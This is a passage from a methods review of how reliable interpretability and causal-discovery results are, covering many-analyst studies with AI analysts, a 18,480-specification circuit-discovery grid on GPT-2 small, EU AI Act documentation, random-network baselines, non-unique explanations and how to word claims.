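The filter removed many of the most biased analyses, which narrowed the gap between the versions but didn't close it. It may not have applied the same standard to all four analysts, because one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the filtering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%, but it may have made fewer errors. A human check of a random sample of the verdicts would help distinguish these explanations.

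In another test, the programs received the written method of one human team from the red-card study and could depart from it where that seemed justified. Their estimates clustered around that team's result, so the details missing from the written method didn't matter much. An analyst could run the same test on a published causal graph or circuit by giving several programs the methods section and checking whether they recover the same arrows or connections.

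*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeats the design of Menkveld and colleagues' many-analyst finance study, using AI analysts. They didn't converge on one answer either, and human researchers also make most of the choices behind their differences. Peer review by other AI programs didn't remove the spread. Where the results did move closer together, the AI analysts seem to have imitated exemplar papers rather than judged the methods on their merits.

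Agreement among AI analysts is also weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training, because copies of one language model can overlook the same things. An AI program can build a large grid of analyses, but that grid still reflects one analyst's judgment of what is reasonable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges this limit. The study ran its analysis once per paper and used a single program to rate the options, so its results don't show how much another program's list of choices would differ.

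### Experts who draw causal graphs

The 29 teams that analyzed the red-card data used 21 different combinations of control variables, and each combination implies assumptions about causes. For example, controlling for a player's position removes any effect of skin tone that works through position. A team should therefore control for position if it is studying referees' bias, but not if it is estimating the total difference in red cards by skin tone.

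Experts can disagree in the same way when they draw a causal graph from their own knowledge. Suppose two experts study the effect of exercise on sleep, and both think stress matters. One believes that stress reduces exercise, and the other believes that exercise reduces stress. Exercise and stress have a correlation of −0.4. With all variables standardised, a regression of sleep on both gives coefficients of 0.2 for exercise and −0.5 for stress.

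| Expert | Graph | Effect of exercise on sleep |
|---|---|---|
| First | stress → exercise, stress → sleep, exercise → sleep | 0.2 |
| Second | exercise → stress, stress → sleep, exercise → sleep | 0.2 + (−0.4)(−0.5) = 0.4 |

The graphs differ in one arrow, but the effect in the second expert's graph is twice as large. Each graph connects all three pairs, so we can't tell from survey data alone which expert is right. A third expert might add an arrow from sleep to mood. That graph would also differ from the first by one arrow, but the effect of exercise would stay at 0.2. Anyone comparing experts' graphs should therefore compare the effects the graphs imply as well as the number of arrows that differ.

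The experts should draw their graphs separately before discussing them, using written definitions of the variables, and should be able to mark an arrow as unknown. Otherwise one confident expert can sway the others into agreement that looks independent, and two experts who understand "stress" differently can appear to disagree about causes.

Several teams could study one neural network in the same way if they all received the same network, prompts and question. Mahale cites an unplanned case, described by Lan and colleagues, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper judged both partly correct but not comparable. Lan and colleagues call for auditing standards in response.

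### A circuit study with seven choices

Mahale's study simulates such analysts with a grid. It covers GPT-2 small and one task, indirect object identification, and varies seven choices:

- the discovery objective, which determines how connections are scored (seven options)
- the ablation operator, which determines what replaces an activation (seven)
- the corrupted prompts (four, used by five of the seven operators)
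- the evaluation metric (four)
- the threshold for accepting a circuit (three)
- the prompt wording (two)
- the random seed that selects the prompts (five)

The operators and corrupted prompts form 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, so the full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

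A fixed program, which Mahale calls the claim map, turned each circuit into a statement for the person who oversees the system. The statement names the layers that dominate the circuit and says how widely the circuit is spread over the network's components. The nine possible statements occurred this often:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
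| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |

The shares of the nine statements, from most to least common, are 41.1%, 28.5%, 8.7%, 6.5%, 6.3%, 3.7%, 3.6%, 1.2% and 0.5%. Their squares add up to 0.268, the probability that two specifications agree, so the flip rate is 73.2%. The exact formula with the counts gives the same result. One of the two most common statements places the behaviour in early layers and the other places it in late layers, and 42% of all pairs of specifications disagree in this way.

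Fixing one choice at a time helps only a little:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The circuits and the statements are most sensitive to different choices. The combination of ablation operator and corrupted prompts accounts for 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounts for less than 1%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would therefore standardise the operator and leave most of the disagreement between statements in place.

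### How much the design contributes to the flip rate

The 8,279 specifications without an acceptable circuit are spread unevenly over the metrics. The threshold rule rejected 0.3% of specifications under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output degrades without the selected parts. It rejected 63% under KL divergence, 68% under logit difference and 78% under sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. It also accounts for 77% of the pairs that share a metric, so the 59.4% mostly describes disagreement under that metric.

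Finding no acceptable circuit is also a conclusion. If "no circuit" is counted as a tenth possible result, it becomes the most common one, at 52%, and the flip rate falls to 67%. The statements are therefore unstable whether or not the discarded analyses are counted.

The claim map matters more. Mahale published it before the main run. The flip rate stays between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed change, and falls to 57% when size is left out of the statement. But any map that names only the dominant layers forces a choice that a human analyst might not make. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for this task has parts in early, middle and late layers. Two analysts could agree on such a mechanism and still get different dominant layers because of a small difference in the balance of connections.

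This objection would be stronger if the circuits behaved alike, but their kappa is almost zero, as mentioned in the second section, so they aren't interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

Most of the disagreement over early versus late layers is between very large circuits and smaller ones. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, which must be "early, distributed" given the counts above. They make up 87% of the circuits that produced it. Of the remaining 4,869 circuits, which have at most 2,000 connections, 68% produced a statement about late layers and 19% produced one about early layers.

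Mahale removes this effect by leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits with equal numbers of connections. The flip rate is then 27.1%, still above the 20% limit he set in advance. But two-fifths of these comparisons are between the largest circuits, which never produce a flip. Without them the rate is 45%, so the 27.1% figure is lower partly because it counts circuits that include too much of the network to support a specific claim.

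As the second section explained, the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones over all specifications (73% against 68%) but more stable at equal sizes (27% against 42%, with the full statement). The table gives the flip rates for each size:

| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
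| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

The discovered circuits are more stable than random ones up to 200 connections and less stable from 500 to 2,000. More than half of the comparisons in the averages come from circuits with ten connections, and these mostly determine the result. Mahale's conclusion that discovered circuits carry information is reasonable for the small circuits, but this test can't show it for the large ones.

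A more basic weakness of the small circuits is their low accuracy. Those with ten connections, a third of the total, were right on only about 51% of prompts, close to what guessing between the two names would give, while the largest circuits reached about 95%. An analyst might defend every setting that led to a ten-connection circuit and still refuse to submit the result. Requiring a minimum accuracy would bring the grid closer to what competent analysts would submit, but it might leave mainly large circuits with an uninformative statement.

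No human analysts took part in the study. It tested only one model on one task, so its results may not hold for other models or tasks. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia 160M with a smaller grid.

### The link to the EU AI Act

Mahale chose this form of statement because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, that documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role.

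None of these passages mentions circuits, and a provider could probably describe a system's general logic by explaining its design and training. The study therefore tests evidence that providers might submit but that the law does not require. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

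Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if it holds across a large enough share of the defensible specifications. With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement must hold in at least 80% of them. In his study, it holds in 41%. A simpler statement for affected people, with only two possible versions, holds in 73%, which is also below the threshold.

A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct, but the provider declares both the grid and the claim map. A narrow grid or a vague statement raises the share. For example, "The system uses several of its components" would pass with 100%. Mahale requires a citation for every setting and published code for the map, which makes these choices visible but doesn't prevent them. A regulator could prevent them by having someone other than the provider set the grid and the form of the statement before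 the provider runs the analysis.

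## Why stability is not correctness, and how to word a claim

A provider could meet Mahale's rule on a grid set by someone else and still file a false statement, because the rule measures only how much the analyses agree. Agreement supports a conclusion only if the analyses are unlikely to share a mistake. Disagreement can be harmless if it concerns details that don't affect the conclusion.

### How a stable result can be wrong

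The error of a numerical estimate has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, and variance is the spread of the estimates around their average. Resampling measures only the variance. If a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high, its readings have a variance of 0 and a squared error of 4 kg², no matter how many are taken.

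The false collider that Faltenbacher and colleagues describe is a similar case. At α = 0.01, analysts who each collected their own 1,000 rows would mostly agree on the same wrong graph.

Tests of circuits can also be biased. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the circuit's connections, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. In their largest model, one small set of connections gave the right answer on about 12% of prompts at the edge level, and source-level evaluation raised this by 85 percentage points. An analyst who repeated only the source-level test could keep getting a high score for a circuit that does very little by itself.

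To detect a bias, the analyst needs a case with a known answer, such as data simulated from a known graph, a network built to use a known mechanism, or a network that has learned nothing.

### Tests on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Their analysis found apparent brain activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks with a similar example, a probe that predicted sentiment from an untrained BERT.

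In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case with indirect object identification. Their simple proposed algorithm checks whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. To look for it in a network, they trained an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate result. They replaced those coordinates with the ones from a run on another prompt, translated everything back, and checked whether the network now gave the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it did.

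With a flexible, non-linear map, this accuracy reached 100% for Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The flexible test therefore couldn't show whether a network does the task.

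For a fair comparison, the analyst should fit a new probe or map to the random network, because one fitted to the trained network would fail on the random one for trivial reasons. A good score on the random network isn't necessarily an error, as with the feature descriptions that Heap and colleagues tested. But if the trained network doesn't score clearly higher, the result isn't evidence of what it learned.

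Random circuits inside a trained network, which Mahale used, test whether the choice of connections matters. They can't show whether training produced the behaviour.

### Why an unstable result can still carry information

Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text and added a control condition that mixes the bands. They extracted circuits with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran it three times, on fresh prompts each time, for every combination of the five conditions and five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

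In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on prompts from another run as on their own, with the first accuracy between 0.990 and 1.017 times the second.

Part of the explanation is that some connections recur across conditions. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. This core also contained most of a copying mechanism known from earlier work, in which some attention heads look at the previous word and others find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. By a separate measure of importance, most connections specific to one condition ranked near or below the cut-off for inclusion, so small changes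 in the data could easily add or remove them.

A stricter core, containing only the connections common to all five conditions, did much worse, retaining 71% of a circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Redundancy can cause this. Suppose a task needs connection c and either a or b. One run may return {a, c} and another {b, c}. Both circuits work, but their intersection, {c}, fails. With three runs, a majority vote would always keep c and one of the other two. With three interchangeable connections, each run might return a different one, and the vote would keep none of them. An analyst who reports a core should therefore test it as a circuit on its own.

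Results can also be unstable because the analyst's choice changed the question. When Méloux and colleagues varied the noise in GPT-2 small's corrupted inputs from 0.01 to 5, agreement between circuits was most variable at around 0.2. They recommend reporting results across a range of noise levels, which can separate components that matter at every level from those that matter only in one range.

A claim about a particular unstable connection is still unsupported. In the copying study's largest model, 90% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one of three runs.

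### When different circuits do the same work

In the copying study, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. An analyst could easily conclude that the network processes rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, Makou and colleagues added the connections specific to one band to the fully shared ones, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band:

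transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition.

If the additional connections for rare words raise accuracy by 0.50 on rare words and by 0.48 on the other conditions, transfer efficiency is 96%. A value near 0 would mean that the connections help only with the words ACDC selected them for.

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
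|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The connections helped all conditions almost equally, while the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%.

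A transfer test is convincing only if it can also detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six networks, direct ablation confirmed that these two rules depended on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211 and a transfer efficiency of about −6%. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

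The evidence for complete equivalence is weaker. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits from the rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

The connections specific to a band also helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in every model. Makou and colleagues suspect that their ablation method caused this advantage, because it was no longer significant when they replaced activations with averages. But in the three largest models the advantage then grew to about 0.05 to 0.07, two to four times its earlier size. The measurements had also become noisier, so the lack of significance is a poor reason to dismiss the advantage. Setting activations to zero removed the advantage, but it also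 left those three models with almost no accuracy to compare. A small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

The study also found that the models reached their final prediction in later layers for rare words than for common ones, a difference the circuits didn't show. Two circuits can thus give interchangeable answers even though the computation differs between inputs.

Mahale considers this study the strongest objection to his own, because a high flip rate would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. He replies that the kappa between his circuits was near zero, staying below 0.05 at every circuit size.

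The reply is weaker than it looks. Raw agreement rose with circuit size, from 52% to 92%, and so did accuracy. The smallest circuits were barely better than guessing, so their disagreement isn't evidence of several working mechanisms. The largest circuits agreed on nearly all prompts, and their low kappa means only that their few errors were unrelated.

Makou and colleagues' agreement figures have the same problem. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. At the circuits' average accuracies of 88% to 96%, circuits with unrelated errors would agree this way on about 79% to 92% of examples. The case for equivalence therefore depends on the transfer tests, which Mahale didn't run.

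Mahale also reports that his regulatory statements differed 33 percentage points more often than the circuits' verdicts. When he compared only circuits of equal size, this gap fell below his threshold of 10 points at six of ten sizes, and at five of those six the verdicts differed more often than the statements. His data therefore don't show that the statements generally exaggerate the differences between mechanisms.

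### Several explanations that pass every test

Méloux and colleagues used very small networks so they could list and test each candidate explanation. One approach is to find a circuit and then interpret its units. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average.

A single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible input pairs. A researcher who counts every activation above 0.5 as "true" has found an OR gate, while one who sets the boundary at 1.5 has found an AND gate. If later units are consistent with both readings, there is no evidence in the data for choosing one over the other.

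The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Exclusive-or, for example, can be computed as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x". Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm approach.

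These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because adding an idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. The perfect matches for two algorithms are harder to dismiss. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once, so networks that learn many tasks may have fewer explanations per task. Making a network larger doesn't remove the problem by itself. The last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

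Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order.
5. The network solves the task.

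Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that matches it perfectly to the network. The second assumption means that each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map could carry out the algorithm itself. It could recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to that output. The experiments with random weights go beyond the theorem, because those networks don't solve the task.

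The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that an analyst could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' map did poorly on test prompts containing names that weren't in the training prompts, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. The analyst can also avoid the theorem by restricting the map to linear functions, but must then assume that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map may be, and researchers have the same difficulty with probes.

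Attributions have a comparable limit. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. A complete attribution must equal f(1) − f(0), so it is 1 for both f = x and f = 3x − 2x². Raising x slightly above 1 increases the first output and lowers the second, though the score is the same in both cases. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version for methods that are complete and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), which include integrated gradients and Shapley values. If the range of possible models is rich enough, such methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model will behave. The scores can still be correct as contributions relative to a baseline. An analyst who wants to know what a small increase would do can change the input and run the model.

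One reply to all these results is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the network. Wu and colleagues answered that the explanation still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour.

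This is a good reply when the user has a definite purpose. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention an engineer plans, the engineer can use either. If their predictions differ, the engineer can run the intervention to find out which is right. The reply doesn't help someone who claims to know how the network computes its answer, because several algorithms may pass the same tests. Nor does it help with inputs or interventions that nobody has tried.

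Others prefer stricter criteria. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, more than one explanation remained even when they kept only the smallest circuits, and they doubt that having one more unit is a good reason to reject a circuit. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Either requirement would reduce the number of candidates, but neither guarantees that only one remains.

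### Two proposed pass marks

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a standard that requires a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The minimum number of samples only makes the mean more precise, and they do not derive the value of 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections.

The average can also hide a serious problem. If eight of nine samples give one circuit and the ninth gives a completely different one, the mean index is still about 0.8. Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which good circuits score too low. In Makou and colleagues' two-rule networks, circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.789, although ablation had confirmed the mechanism and the circuits transferred almost perfectly. These circuits came from three fresh data sets rather than 100 bootstrap samples, so the comparison is only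 approximate, but it suggests that 0.8 is a poor boundary between real and spurious mechanisms.

Mahale considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% for his rule about the most common conclusion. The tolerance is a policy choice and should depend on how much harm a wrong statement would do. Weighting every specification equally is also arbitrary, because a setting that few experts would use counts as much as the usual one.

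His 20% limit on the flip rate is stricter than allowing 20% of specifications to disagree with the majority. If 80% of specifications give one conclusion and 20% give another, the flip rate is about 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 32%. With two conclusions, a flip rate of 20% requires about 89% of specifications to agree. Anyone writing "20% disagreement" into a regulation would have to specify which measure they mean.

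Both pass marks are more useful as rules for what to report. An analyst can report the mean index alongside the circuit's size and accuracy. The share of analyses that reach the leading conclusion can appear with the full grid and the number of analyses discarded at each setting. Running the same procedure on a network with a known mechanism would show what scores a correct answer typically gets. If a pass mark is still necessary, the analyst could base it on those scores and set it before the main analysis.

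### Wording a claim

A claim should name the conditions of the test and go no further than the test supports. The word "necessary" needs special care. If either of two connections is enough for a task, removing either one alone has no effect. The analyst can say that neither is necessary by itself, but not that the network doesn't use them. To find out whether the pair is necessary, the analyst has to remove both at once.

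In the table, the figures in the suggested wordings are only examples.

| Claim | Test it needs | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| An edge exists in a causal graph | Repeat the analysis with resampled rows and other column orders, independence tests and thresholds. Check whether coarse categories could explain the edge. | "Exercise and sleep were directly connected in 72 of 75 analyses, assuming no unmeasured common cause." |
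| An arrow has a particular direction | Check whether the CPDAG directs the arrow under every defensible setting. If it doesn't, use an experiment or state the background knowledge. | "Given the stated assumptions, the data support exercise → sleep." Otherwise: "The data do not determine the direction." |
| A feature mattered to an output | State the output, method and baseline. Try other defensible baselines, then change the feature and rerun the network. | "Compared with a typical applicant, savings added 3 points to this rating." |
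| A property is encoded | Compare the probe with random labels, surface features and a random network. Test it on data from another source. | "A linear probe can decode sentiment from this layer on both sets of reviews." |
| A component is necessary | Ablate it with more than one replacement value and on new prompts. Compare the effect with that of random components. | "With this component set to its average activation, accuracy on these prompts fell from 95% to 50%." |
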